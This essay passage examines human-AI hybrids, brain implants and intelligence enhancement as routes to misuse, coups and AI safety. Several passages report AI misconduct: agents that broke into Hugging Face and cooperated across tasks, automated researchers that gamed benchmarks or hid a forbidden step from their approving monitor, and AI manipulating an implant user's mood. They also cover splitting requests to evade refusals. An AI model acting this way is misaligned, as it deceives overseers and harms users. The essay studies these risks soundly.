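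A hybrid also has a fallback that standalone AI lacks, because switching off the AI leaves an ordinary person. This works well for someone who uses a chatbot at the office, but it would be much harder with someone who speaks through an implant or has relied on one for years. Switching off the implant would injure her, and she could ask a court to forbid it.

### The enhanced wrongdoer

The agents at Hugging Face did damage nobody had asked for. A hybrid can also do damage because its human member wants to, and in that case it becomes more dangerous as the human and the AI work together better.

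The best evidence on whether AI can make an unskilled wrongdoer competent comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, while the other also had the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

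Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results were slightly better for AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

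The participants were weak partners for the AI. The models often made mistakes on the more technical work, and the participants, as novices, may not have known enough to notice. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn more about using a pipette by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

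The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the much lower rates they found, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. But the trial also made success easier than it would be in reality, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks.

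In June 2026, Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a different group, writing that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought its weaker Sonnet 5 model would give limited help to people without the necessary skills, but was unsure how much it might speed up those who already had them.

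These are a company's overall judgements about its own products, so they aren't directly comparable with the trial's percentages. They don't contradict the trial either, because Hong and colleagues tested novices using 2025 models, while the warning about Mythos 5 concerns capable organisations using a 2026 model.

Skilled people may also be more dangerous with AI because a long project fails if any step fails. Suppose a project has ten steps. A novice who gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI raises his success at each step to 60 per cent, he succeeds about six times in 1,000. An expert who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 35 per cent of attempts. If AI raises that 90 per cent to 95, she succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts.

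The numbers are invented, and real people can repeat a failed step. But the example shows how AI might help the novice more at each step, while most of the added danger still comes from helping the expert. So the medical finding that junior clinicians gain more than senior ones may not apply to weapons.

People can misuse standalone AI too, but the AI may refuse, and for now it can't easily collect a parcel, rent a laboratory or reassure a suspicious supplier. A human partner can do all three. She can also get around refusals by splitting a forbidden project into requests that each look innocent and doing the most incriminating parts herself. If standalone AI becomes able to do the whole job, the hybrid will add less danger, because a wrongdoer will only need to give the order.

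### Enhanced elites and coups

Vinge's "sinister elite" could consist entirely of people who weren't sinister at the start. niplav thinks that an attempt to make people superintelligent would most likely enhance only a small group, whose members might then become "drunk with power". A small lead could also grow without any plot, because enhanced people would probably earn more and could spend the money on further enhancement. Access to implants may be more unequal than access to chatbots, because every implant currently needs a surgeon.

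In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse a more direct way for a few people to take power. They consider AI systems that outperform top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use such systems to stage a coup, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

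*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today depend on other people. They need soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate. AI could weaken this check in several ways. Leaders might replace these people with AI workers loyal only to them. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group might have capabilities that nobody else can use or defend against.

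A general who plans a coup with AI and directs the AI as events unfold is part of a hybrid. Coups of this kind are therefore largely a hybrid danger, and perfectly obedient AI would make that danger worse. If the AI took power for itself, that would be loss of control instead.

The number of people who must take part matters more than whether any human is involved. If an army has 10,000 armed drones and each fires only with its own soldier's consent, a general who wants to use them all against the government needs 10,000 accomplices. If he and his AI control all the drones, he needs none. Both armies are human-AI hybrids, but only in the first can soldiers still check the general's power by refusing to take part.

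A coup led by a person could also make an AI takeover easier. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued in a comment that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. Very few people would then be able to stop an AI with its own goals. Having several AI systems watch one another might not prevent this, since the agents at Hugging Face found ways to cooperate even though they were working on separate problems.

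Offering enhancement to everyone, as Musk proposes, would weaken such an elite but increase the number of enhanced wrongdoers. If one person in a million would use extreme intelligence to commit mass murder, 1,000 enhanced people would probably include none, while a billion would include about 1,000. Enhanced police officers and vaccine designers would work against them. Their success would depend on whether attack or defence is easier, which probably differs between, say, computer viruses and biological ones.

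### What could someone do with access to a brain?

A chatbot can change a user's opinions, but she can reread what it wrote or show it to a friend. An implant that writes to the brain could influence her without leaving anything for her to examine.

niplav argues that this would make it easier for an unaligned AI to hijack a person and act through her, for instance by having her start more copies of it on better computers. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them with words, but the brain didn't evolve to resist attacks on its neurons. Limiting the implant to a few brain regions might not be enough, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into separate parts, and it would also make the implant less useful. An implant that only reads would avoid this particular danger, though it might teach the AI about human psychology more quickly.

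Parts of this scenario have a basis in real devices. Doctors have used deep brain stimulation to treat chronic pain and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so stimulation can affect feelings as well as movement. In 2013, researchers at the University of Washington recorded one person's brain activity from outside the skull, sent the signal over the internet and used a magnetic pulse to move another person's hand. Researchers have found security flaws in existing BCIs that could let an attacker injure users or influence their behaviour.

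The rest is conjecture, because moving a hand is very different from making someone adopt a plan. To insert a belief, an attacker would need knowledge of the brain that engineers don't have, the same knowledge they would need to load a textbook into it.

Cruder attacks would not need that knowledge. Someone who could switch off an implant that controls a tremor, or make it cause pain, could blackmail its owner. An AI that could slightly improve its user's mood whenever she agreed with it might gradually change her judgement without putting any thoughts into her mind. Nobody has shown that this would work, but it seems much closer than taking over her mind to what brain stimulation can already do.

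### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

A 2020 paper that niplav cites argues that BCIs could keep totalitarian governments in power indefinitely. Such governments usually fall because of foreign enemies or opposition at home, and nuclear weapons already discourage invasion. Implants that read the brain could expose disloyalty, even in officials who hide it well, and implants that write to the brain could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them.

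The paper argues that if BCIs stopped dictatorships from becoming democracies, freedom would slowly disappear even if democracies became no more fragile, because some democracies would still become dictatorships and would never change back.

Suppose each democracy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any century, and each dictatorship has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a democracy. In the long run, about two-thirds of countries would be democracies. If dictatorships never ended, no new democracies would replace those that fell, and only about 35 per cent of today's democracies would remain after ten centuries.

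The paper also estimates the chance of permanent worldwide totalitarianism through BCIs in the next 100 years. It multiplies five guesses:

- a 70 per cent chance that the technology arrives and becomes popular
- a 30 per cent chance that some governments use it to control their people
- a 5 per cent chance that totalitarianism then spreads worldwide
- a 90 per cent chance that it reaches everyone
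- a 90 per cent chance that it lasts indefinitely

The result is 0.85 per cent, which the paper rounds to 1 per cent. A less cautious set of guesses gives 5.4 per cent. These figures are only as reliable as the guesses, and little evidence supports the third, the chance of worldwide spread. If that chance were 0.5 per cent, the cautious total would fall below 0.1 per cent. The paper also relies on optimistic forecasts by BCI researchers. In a 2011 survey, 64 per cent of them expected BCI prostheses to be on sale within ten years, but the paper concedes that nearly ten years later they were not.

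Dictators would also face practical problems. Today's decoders need cooperative users to learn from, and a dissident could refuse or think about something else. Dictators would also have to control the engineers and officials who run the system, and someone would still have to succeed them when they died.

Forced surgery on a whole population sounds implausible, but people might choose to get implants because they are useful, just as they carry phones that track their location. They might get them first to treat illness and later to concentrate better at work. A future government could then take control of the devices.

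The strongest reason to doubt that BCIs would be decisive is that a dictator with a loyal AI workforce might not need them. AI could read everyone's messages, watch every street and replace disobedient soldiers without anyone having surgery. These abilities make permanent dictatorship more plausible, but the danger comes more from AI in general than from implants.

### What rules exist?

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They asked governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advised against using neurotechnology on children for anything but treatment, and warned about employers using it to monitor staff.

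Some laws protect neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so it doesn't cover a person's mood that an AI infers from her typing. Privacy laws also deal mostly with reading from the brain and do little about devices that write to it.

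Medical-device rules cover both implants that read from the brain and those that write to it. In the United States, the FDA assesses whether an implant is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have also had to explain how they will find and fix security flaws, which should make hijacking harder. But the FDA mainly protects the patient, and its approval process isn't designed to judge what an enhanced person might do to others. Hybrids that work through an ordinary screen usually don't need this approval.

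The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dealing with an AI that manipulates its human partner. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier.

These rules deal with people, who have rights and duties, and products, which somebody made or used. None of them treats a hybrid as an agent. This works when a fraudster uses a chatbot, because a court can hold him responsible for what he chose to do with it.

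Legal accountability would work less well if software acted on wishes that its user never confirmed. Suppose a trader's implant detects a passing hope that a rival company will fail, and her AI bets against the company's shares using leaked information. She never decided to break the law, the AI can't stand trial, and the manufacturer can show that the device worked as designed. A court could still make her pay for the harm because she used such a system, much as owners of dangerous animals can be liable without being careless. That would give her a good reason to confirm each trade, even though it would slow her down.

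## Could enhanced people make advanced AI safer?

Enhanced people might make AI safer even if they can't stay ahead of it for long. They would have to work out how to align advanced AI, or how to stop people from building it too soon, while their thinking still made a difference. Three proposals describe how they could do this. Two would turn researchers into hybrids. The third relies mainly on biology and would produce smarter people who might not be hybrids.

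### Training AI to work with researchers

AI companies already train models on text the models wrote themselves, and have models grade their own answers. The next step would be AI that does AI research without people. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that developers should instead aim for "co-improvement", in which AI does research with people so that both get better at it.

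Under this plan, developers would first write benchmarks that measure how well an AI helps people do research, then train models to score higher on them. AI got better at coding once companies made it a target, and Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, expect collaboration to improve the same way. The skills would cover the whole research cycle, from choosing a problem to explaining why an experiment failed. People and AI would also develop the AI's values and safety methods together. If this worked, AI would eventually give people abilities far beyond their present ones, a result Weston and Foerster call co-superintelligence.

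They think co-improvement would be faster than full automation because AI can't yet find the next big idea alone, and safer because people could redirect the work at every step. A system told to "solve AI" by itself might pursue a version of the goal that leaves out what people need.

This is a position paper with no experiments. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions, but they also expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Such a system wouldn't need people for its research, so the plan makes AI safer only if people use the years before that point well.

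### Using language models to extend thought

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) wanted alignment researchers to avoid AI agents altogether. They preferred base models, language models that companies haven't yet trained to act as assistants. A base model predicts how a text might continue, adds a fragment, and predicts again. Its output follows no consistent goal and easily drifts off topic.

Most developers treat these traits as faults. Kees and Janus argued that correcting them would give the model what it lacks to become a dangerous autonomous agent, so the researcher should provide what is missing herself. She would set the purpose, remember the long argument and keep it grounded in reality, while the model contributed wide knowledge and a steady supply of new, strange ideas.

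Their main example is Loom, a program that shows a model's possible continuations of a text as a tree. A researcher can grow several branches from any point, cut the bad ones and continue from the best. This makes an unreliable model more useful, because only its best output matters. If one continuation in 20 contains a good idea, 60 continuations have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The researcher still has to recognise the good idea, and the branches may influence her, as the suggestions in the co-writing experiment influenced its participants.

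Kees and Janus expected a powerful agent to take control of the future by default, and aimed only to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models first. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to their approach, notes that two AI safety training programmes pursued it in 2023. Most of the evidence for the approach was Janus's own experience of using it.

Part of the case is now out of date because companies built the agents anyway, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. An alignment researcher who refuses to use agents therefore no longer does much to delay their development. She might still think better with a tool like Loom than with an agent that gives her a finished answer, but nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled trial.

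### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to shut down frontier AI development and then make some people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they argue against leaving alignment to AI. They say an AI that could solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be clever enough to be dangerous. Researchers also can't check whether its solution is safe, and they have no known right answers to train it on.

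Advocates of human enhancement trust enhanced humans more than AI because people come "pre-aligned". A somewhat smarter person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI that has learned to sound human may have very different motives. The enhanced person would also only need to become able to design a superintelligence whose workings people understood, rather than grow into one herself and stay sane.

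Yudkowsky and Soares mostly hope that enhancement would make people better at judging when an idea is wrong. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and many scientists defend a favourite theory long after the evidence has turned against it. The world usually survives such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive one about superintelligence. They therefore want researchers who expect a plan to work only when it will, and suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might reach that standard.

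Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before he turned to human intelligence, states the goal more exactly. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls for many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 205 on the usual scale, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, so probably nobody alive has. He compares several methods, including brain implants, added brain tissue and gene editing in adults, in a table whose numbers he labels as made up. He prefers reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children.

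Benson-Tilsen is wary of running a brain as software, partly because its values might drift. Engineers would have to fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work. The deeper brain structures that matter most for values are also more varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to copy.

The trust that these writers place in enhanced people has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares want the researchers to be visibly altruistic from the start, and want their intelligence to rise slowly, inside an institution with good incentives. They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. Their argument also works best for small changes. Someone with an IQ of 205 might resemble her neighbours less than they expect, and Benson-Tilsen himself concedes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that nobody understands what people at such extremes would be like. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.)

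### Can people with AI judge an AI's work?

Co-improvement and cyborgism both need people who can tell good AI work from bad. Judging that work gets harder as AI becomes more capable than its supervisors, and research on this problem is called scalable oversight.

In an early attempt in 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to those of human contractors 63 per cent of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the contractors did, but it reported some that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

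This result favors hybrids more than most of the medical trials did. The model found the problems and the person rejected the false alarms, so each made up for the other's main weakness. But models and the code they write have changed a lot since then, and people can reject false alarms only while they understand the code.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, studied a different task, checking whether an AI's factual claims were true. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant further improved their accuracy. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

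That finding supports the precaution of letting people form their own view first. It also suggests that an assistant can help most by showing the supervisor more information, and that a persuasive explanation may do harm. Neither experiment tested people supervising an AI that was trying to deceive them, the case that matters most for safety.

### Automated researchers and human ideas

By 2026, AI agents were doing alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model comply with harmful requests).

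For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their code and results, so each could build on the others' methods.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a single benchmark with no improvement reduces the combined score to zero. A method that closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40 per cent. Methods also failed if they made the model significantly worse at general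 tasks.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced some of the same faults with very little human involvement.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods of their own. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours per idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human ideas. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers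 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct comparison. The agents could revise their methods after every score, but the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw the results. The geometric mean added to the researchers' disadvantage, because they couldn't fix an idea that failed on a single benchmark. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

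However, the agents cost much less per hour than the researchers. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200. Agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing used for training, so five could work for the full 48 hours for about $960.

A second test is more relevant to co-improvement. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 more times, each time starting from one human idea, and compared these runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs with human ideas did no better. This suggests that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little. It doesn't show that human thinking was useless, because both groups of agents had read the same literature, which people wrote.

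Weston and Foerster could fairly reply that handing over an idea at the start isn't collaboration. The person in these runs never saw a result, questioned a method or noticed that the agents were wasting time. A human supervisor who did these things might have helped the failed NeurIPS projects. But on problems with a clear score, supporters of co-improvement now have to show that a person improves the work.

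Chen and colleagues suggest another division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Choosing what to measure is hard. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 records of agents' work that they monitored. Some agents built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the AI system that approved their code. The true rate may be higher, because monitoring can miss cases.

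The study deals with faults that people already know how to measure, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry, which is faults that nobody can test for safely. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a possible way to get from the first kind to the second. Automated researchers would do a huge amount of work on testing and improving oversight methods, which would give people better tools for judging the harder research. The essay acknowledges, though, that the automated researchers might themselves be scheming.

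### Would better AI cancel the gain?

niplav's objection to implants is that progress in AI would soon cancel a fixed gain in human ability. The same objection applies to any one-off enhancement.

If an enhancement multiplies human ability by k, and AI ability doubles every T months, the advantage lasts for:

T × log₂(k) months

If AI capability doubles every year, doubling a person's intelligence delays the point at which AI overtakes them by one year, and an eightfold increase delays it by three. These numbers are only illustrative, because there is no unit for measuring whether a person has become twice as intelligent. But the pattern is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise increasingly capable AI by slightly enhancing the supervisor.

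The objection is much weaker when applied to people trying to solve alignment. A supervisor has to keep up with AI every day, whereas a researcher may need to find a solution only once. If the solution is beyond today's best researchers but within reach of someone slightly better, a small enhancement could be enough to find it, and later progress in AI wouldn't undo it. This assumes that a solution for one generation of AI also works for the next, which may not be true.

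Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by proposing to stop AI development first, since enhanced people would keep any advantage over AI for as long as AI didn't improve. A human-AI hybrid gets better whenever its AI does, as supporters of co-improvement might point out, but so does the same AI working alone. Whether the hybrid outperforms that AI then depends on what the person adds.

### Would AI development speed up too?

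A tool that helps alignment researchers will usually also help the people who make AI more capable. For this reason, niplav expects no net benefit from widespread implants that raise only intelligence.

Enhancement could even make things worse by bringing dangerous AI sooner. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs 30 more years of research and dangerous AI needs 20. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 15 years and dangerous AI takes 10. Dangerous AI still arrives first, and it arrives ten years earlier. In this example, alignment would be solved first only if enhancement sped it up more than 1.5 times as much as it sped up the rest of AI research.

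In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen makes the strongest case he can against his own work, giving reasons to expect the reverse. Researchers who make AI more capable can run experiments and see at once what works. Their ideas combine easily, and many people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers often make progress by discovering why a whole class of solutions fails, and everyone has to understand that before continuing. Lawmaking would benefit even less, because legislators and voters need time to hear an argument and decide what to do.

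He answers in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that good outcomes take more thought than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but curing her that way takes a great deal of knowledge. Extra intelligence should therefore help most with the hardest task, which he thinks is making AI safe. He also expects smarter leaders of AI companies to see the danger more clearly. Others would find it harder to carry on if nearly everyone who was plainly smarter and better informed told them to stop. And if millions of brilliant people were curing diseases, the promise of cures would be a weaker excuse for taking risks with AI.

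He also applies a test Bostrom devised for arguments about enhancement. Few people think making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, so unless today's level of intelligence happens to be ideal, raising it should help. The objection is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction might do harm.

These arguments don't settle which effect is larger. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment gains most from a few extremely clever people, while other AI research also gains from many people who are somewhat cleverer. If so, AI assistants that make every researcher slightly better would help other AI research more than alignment. Weston and Foerster don't try to prevent this spillover, because they want AI research to go faster. They argue that more capable models can be safer, and that some jailbreaks work only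 because a model doesn't understand that someone is tricking it.

Restricting who gets enhanced would help in theory. niplav suggests that a company with a strong lead in implants could supply them only to organisations that work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks such restrictions would be unfair and mostly unworkable, so he assumes that anyone could have the technology. A halt to AI development would also reduce the spillover but not eliminate it. Inspectors could find a large data centre much more easily than a few brilliant people with ordinary computers working out the theory of a new kind of AI, which is the research Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to speed up most.

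### Would smarter people be wiser?

The people who build advanced AI are already very intelligent. As niplav points out, if they are endangering everyone, they must be short of something else, such as wisdom. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares the danger to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult. The child would do a great deal of damage unless they also had an adult's self-control.

A reader of that essay argued that there may be several million people with an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI, though the subject is now famous. The reader concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little to help people see what matters most. This is rough evidence, since most of those people have other jobs and some have looked at the arguments and disagree. But it counts against the hope that smarter people would see the danger automatically, and Benson-Tilsen says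 this question is probably his most important uncertainty.

He replies that judgement is a difficult mental skill, so greater intelligence should improve it somewhat. niplav suggests that wisdom may not be a separate trait, and that people may differ only in which arguments they have heard. In that case, people who could take in more information would be persuaded sooner.

Benson-Tilsen also replies that some people are already wise, even though wisdom is harder to measure than IQ and probably harder to raise. If one person in 100 has the wisdom that alignment requires, and 10,000 people become brilliant, about 100 of them will have that wisdom. They might be enough to solve alignment. But the other 9,900 would be brilliant without being wise enough, and some of them would want to build AI.

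Yudkowsky and Soares would select who gets enhanced, which conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's assumption of open access. Choosing altruistic people should reduce the number of enhanced people with bad motives. It would do less to exclude kind people with poor judgement, and whoever did the choosing would have to be wise enough to do it well.

### Would enhancement arrive in time?

The biological methods are slow because children take time to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ* on this objection puts the delay at 15 to 20 years or more. A comment on *New cause area*, another post about human enhancement, says it would take 20 to 25 years for an enhanced newborn to become an active researcher. The technology isn't ready either. One estimate in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years.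 Adding the shortest delay, 15 years, means the first of these researchers would start work in 20 to 25 years, between about 2046 and 2051. A more sceptical reader guessed 50 years, because doctors would want to see one mildly enhanced generation grow up healthy before trying anything stronger.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but according to the *FAQ*, it would probably still take decades unless governments fund something like the Manhattan Project. Researchers can learn which genes matter by studying people who are already alive, but they have no such data for changes to adult brains. They would have to try one method after another, with months or years between results. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in an implant might take several years, and a useful device might need several such increases. Bashkansky is much more optimistic and hopes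 that BCIs will speed up thinking by 2035.

Forecasts for AI vary widely. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gave one of the faster ones in *The Problem* (2025). It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. If this forecast is right, even the earliest reprogenetic researchers would probably be too late. In Chen's study, the agents overtook the human ideas within hours, which makes rapid automation of at least some AI research easy to believe.

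Benson-Tilsen expects slower progress. He argues that today's models got most of their abilities by copying knowledge people had already worked out, need far more examples than people do to learn something, and seldom come up with good new concepts. He also doubts that AI will speed up the most important research, because writing code isn't what holds it back. The rejected NeurIPS projects fit this view, and so do Anthropic's records, in which people were involved in all the measured research. He therefore thinks nobody should be more than about 80 per cent confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within 15 years. By AGI he means AI that can learn and improve itself well enough that it would probably take over the world soon after being built.

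He admits that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that a small chance of reprogenetics arriving in time is still valuable. The *FAQ* calculates the value of having enhanced people save the world in year 40 instead of year 50, if AGI has a constant 5 or 10 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does. The table adds a faster case, and the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after 25 years.

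| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI after 25 years | Risk avoided by success in year 40, not 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 7% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.01 percentage points |

The calculation assumes that AGI would kill everyone and that enhanced people would certainly succeed, so the last column is a best case. The argument fails quickly as the yearly chance of AGI rises. But few people are certain of one forecast. Someone who gives equal weight to yearly chances of 2 and 20 per cent should put the chance of no AGI after 25 years at about 30 per cent, nearly all of it from the slower case. Such a person could sensibly support some work on enhancement while expecting it to come too late.

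Co-improvement and cyborgism don't have this delay, because researchers can start with the AI they already have. But these approaches may stop being useful sooner, since they help with safety only while people can still judge or improve the AI's work.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept the timing objection. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers couldn't win a race against AI companies. They want many such researchers to have years or decades to work, which is why the halt has to come first. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is a top priority, but warns that it would be wasted if nobody used it to prepare a lasting solution. If enhancement is the only such solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.
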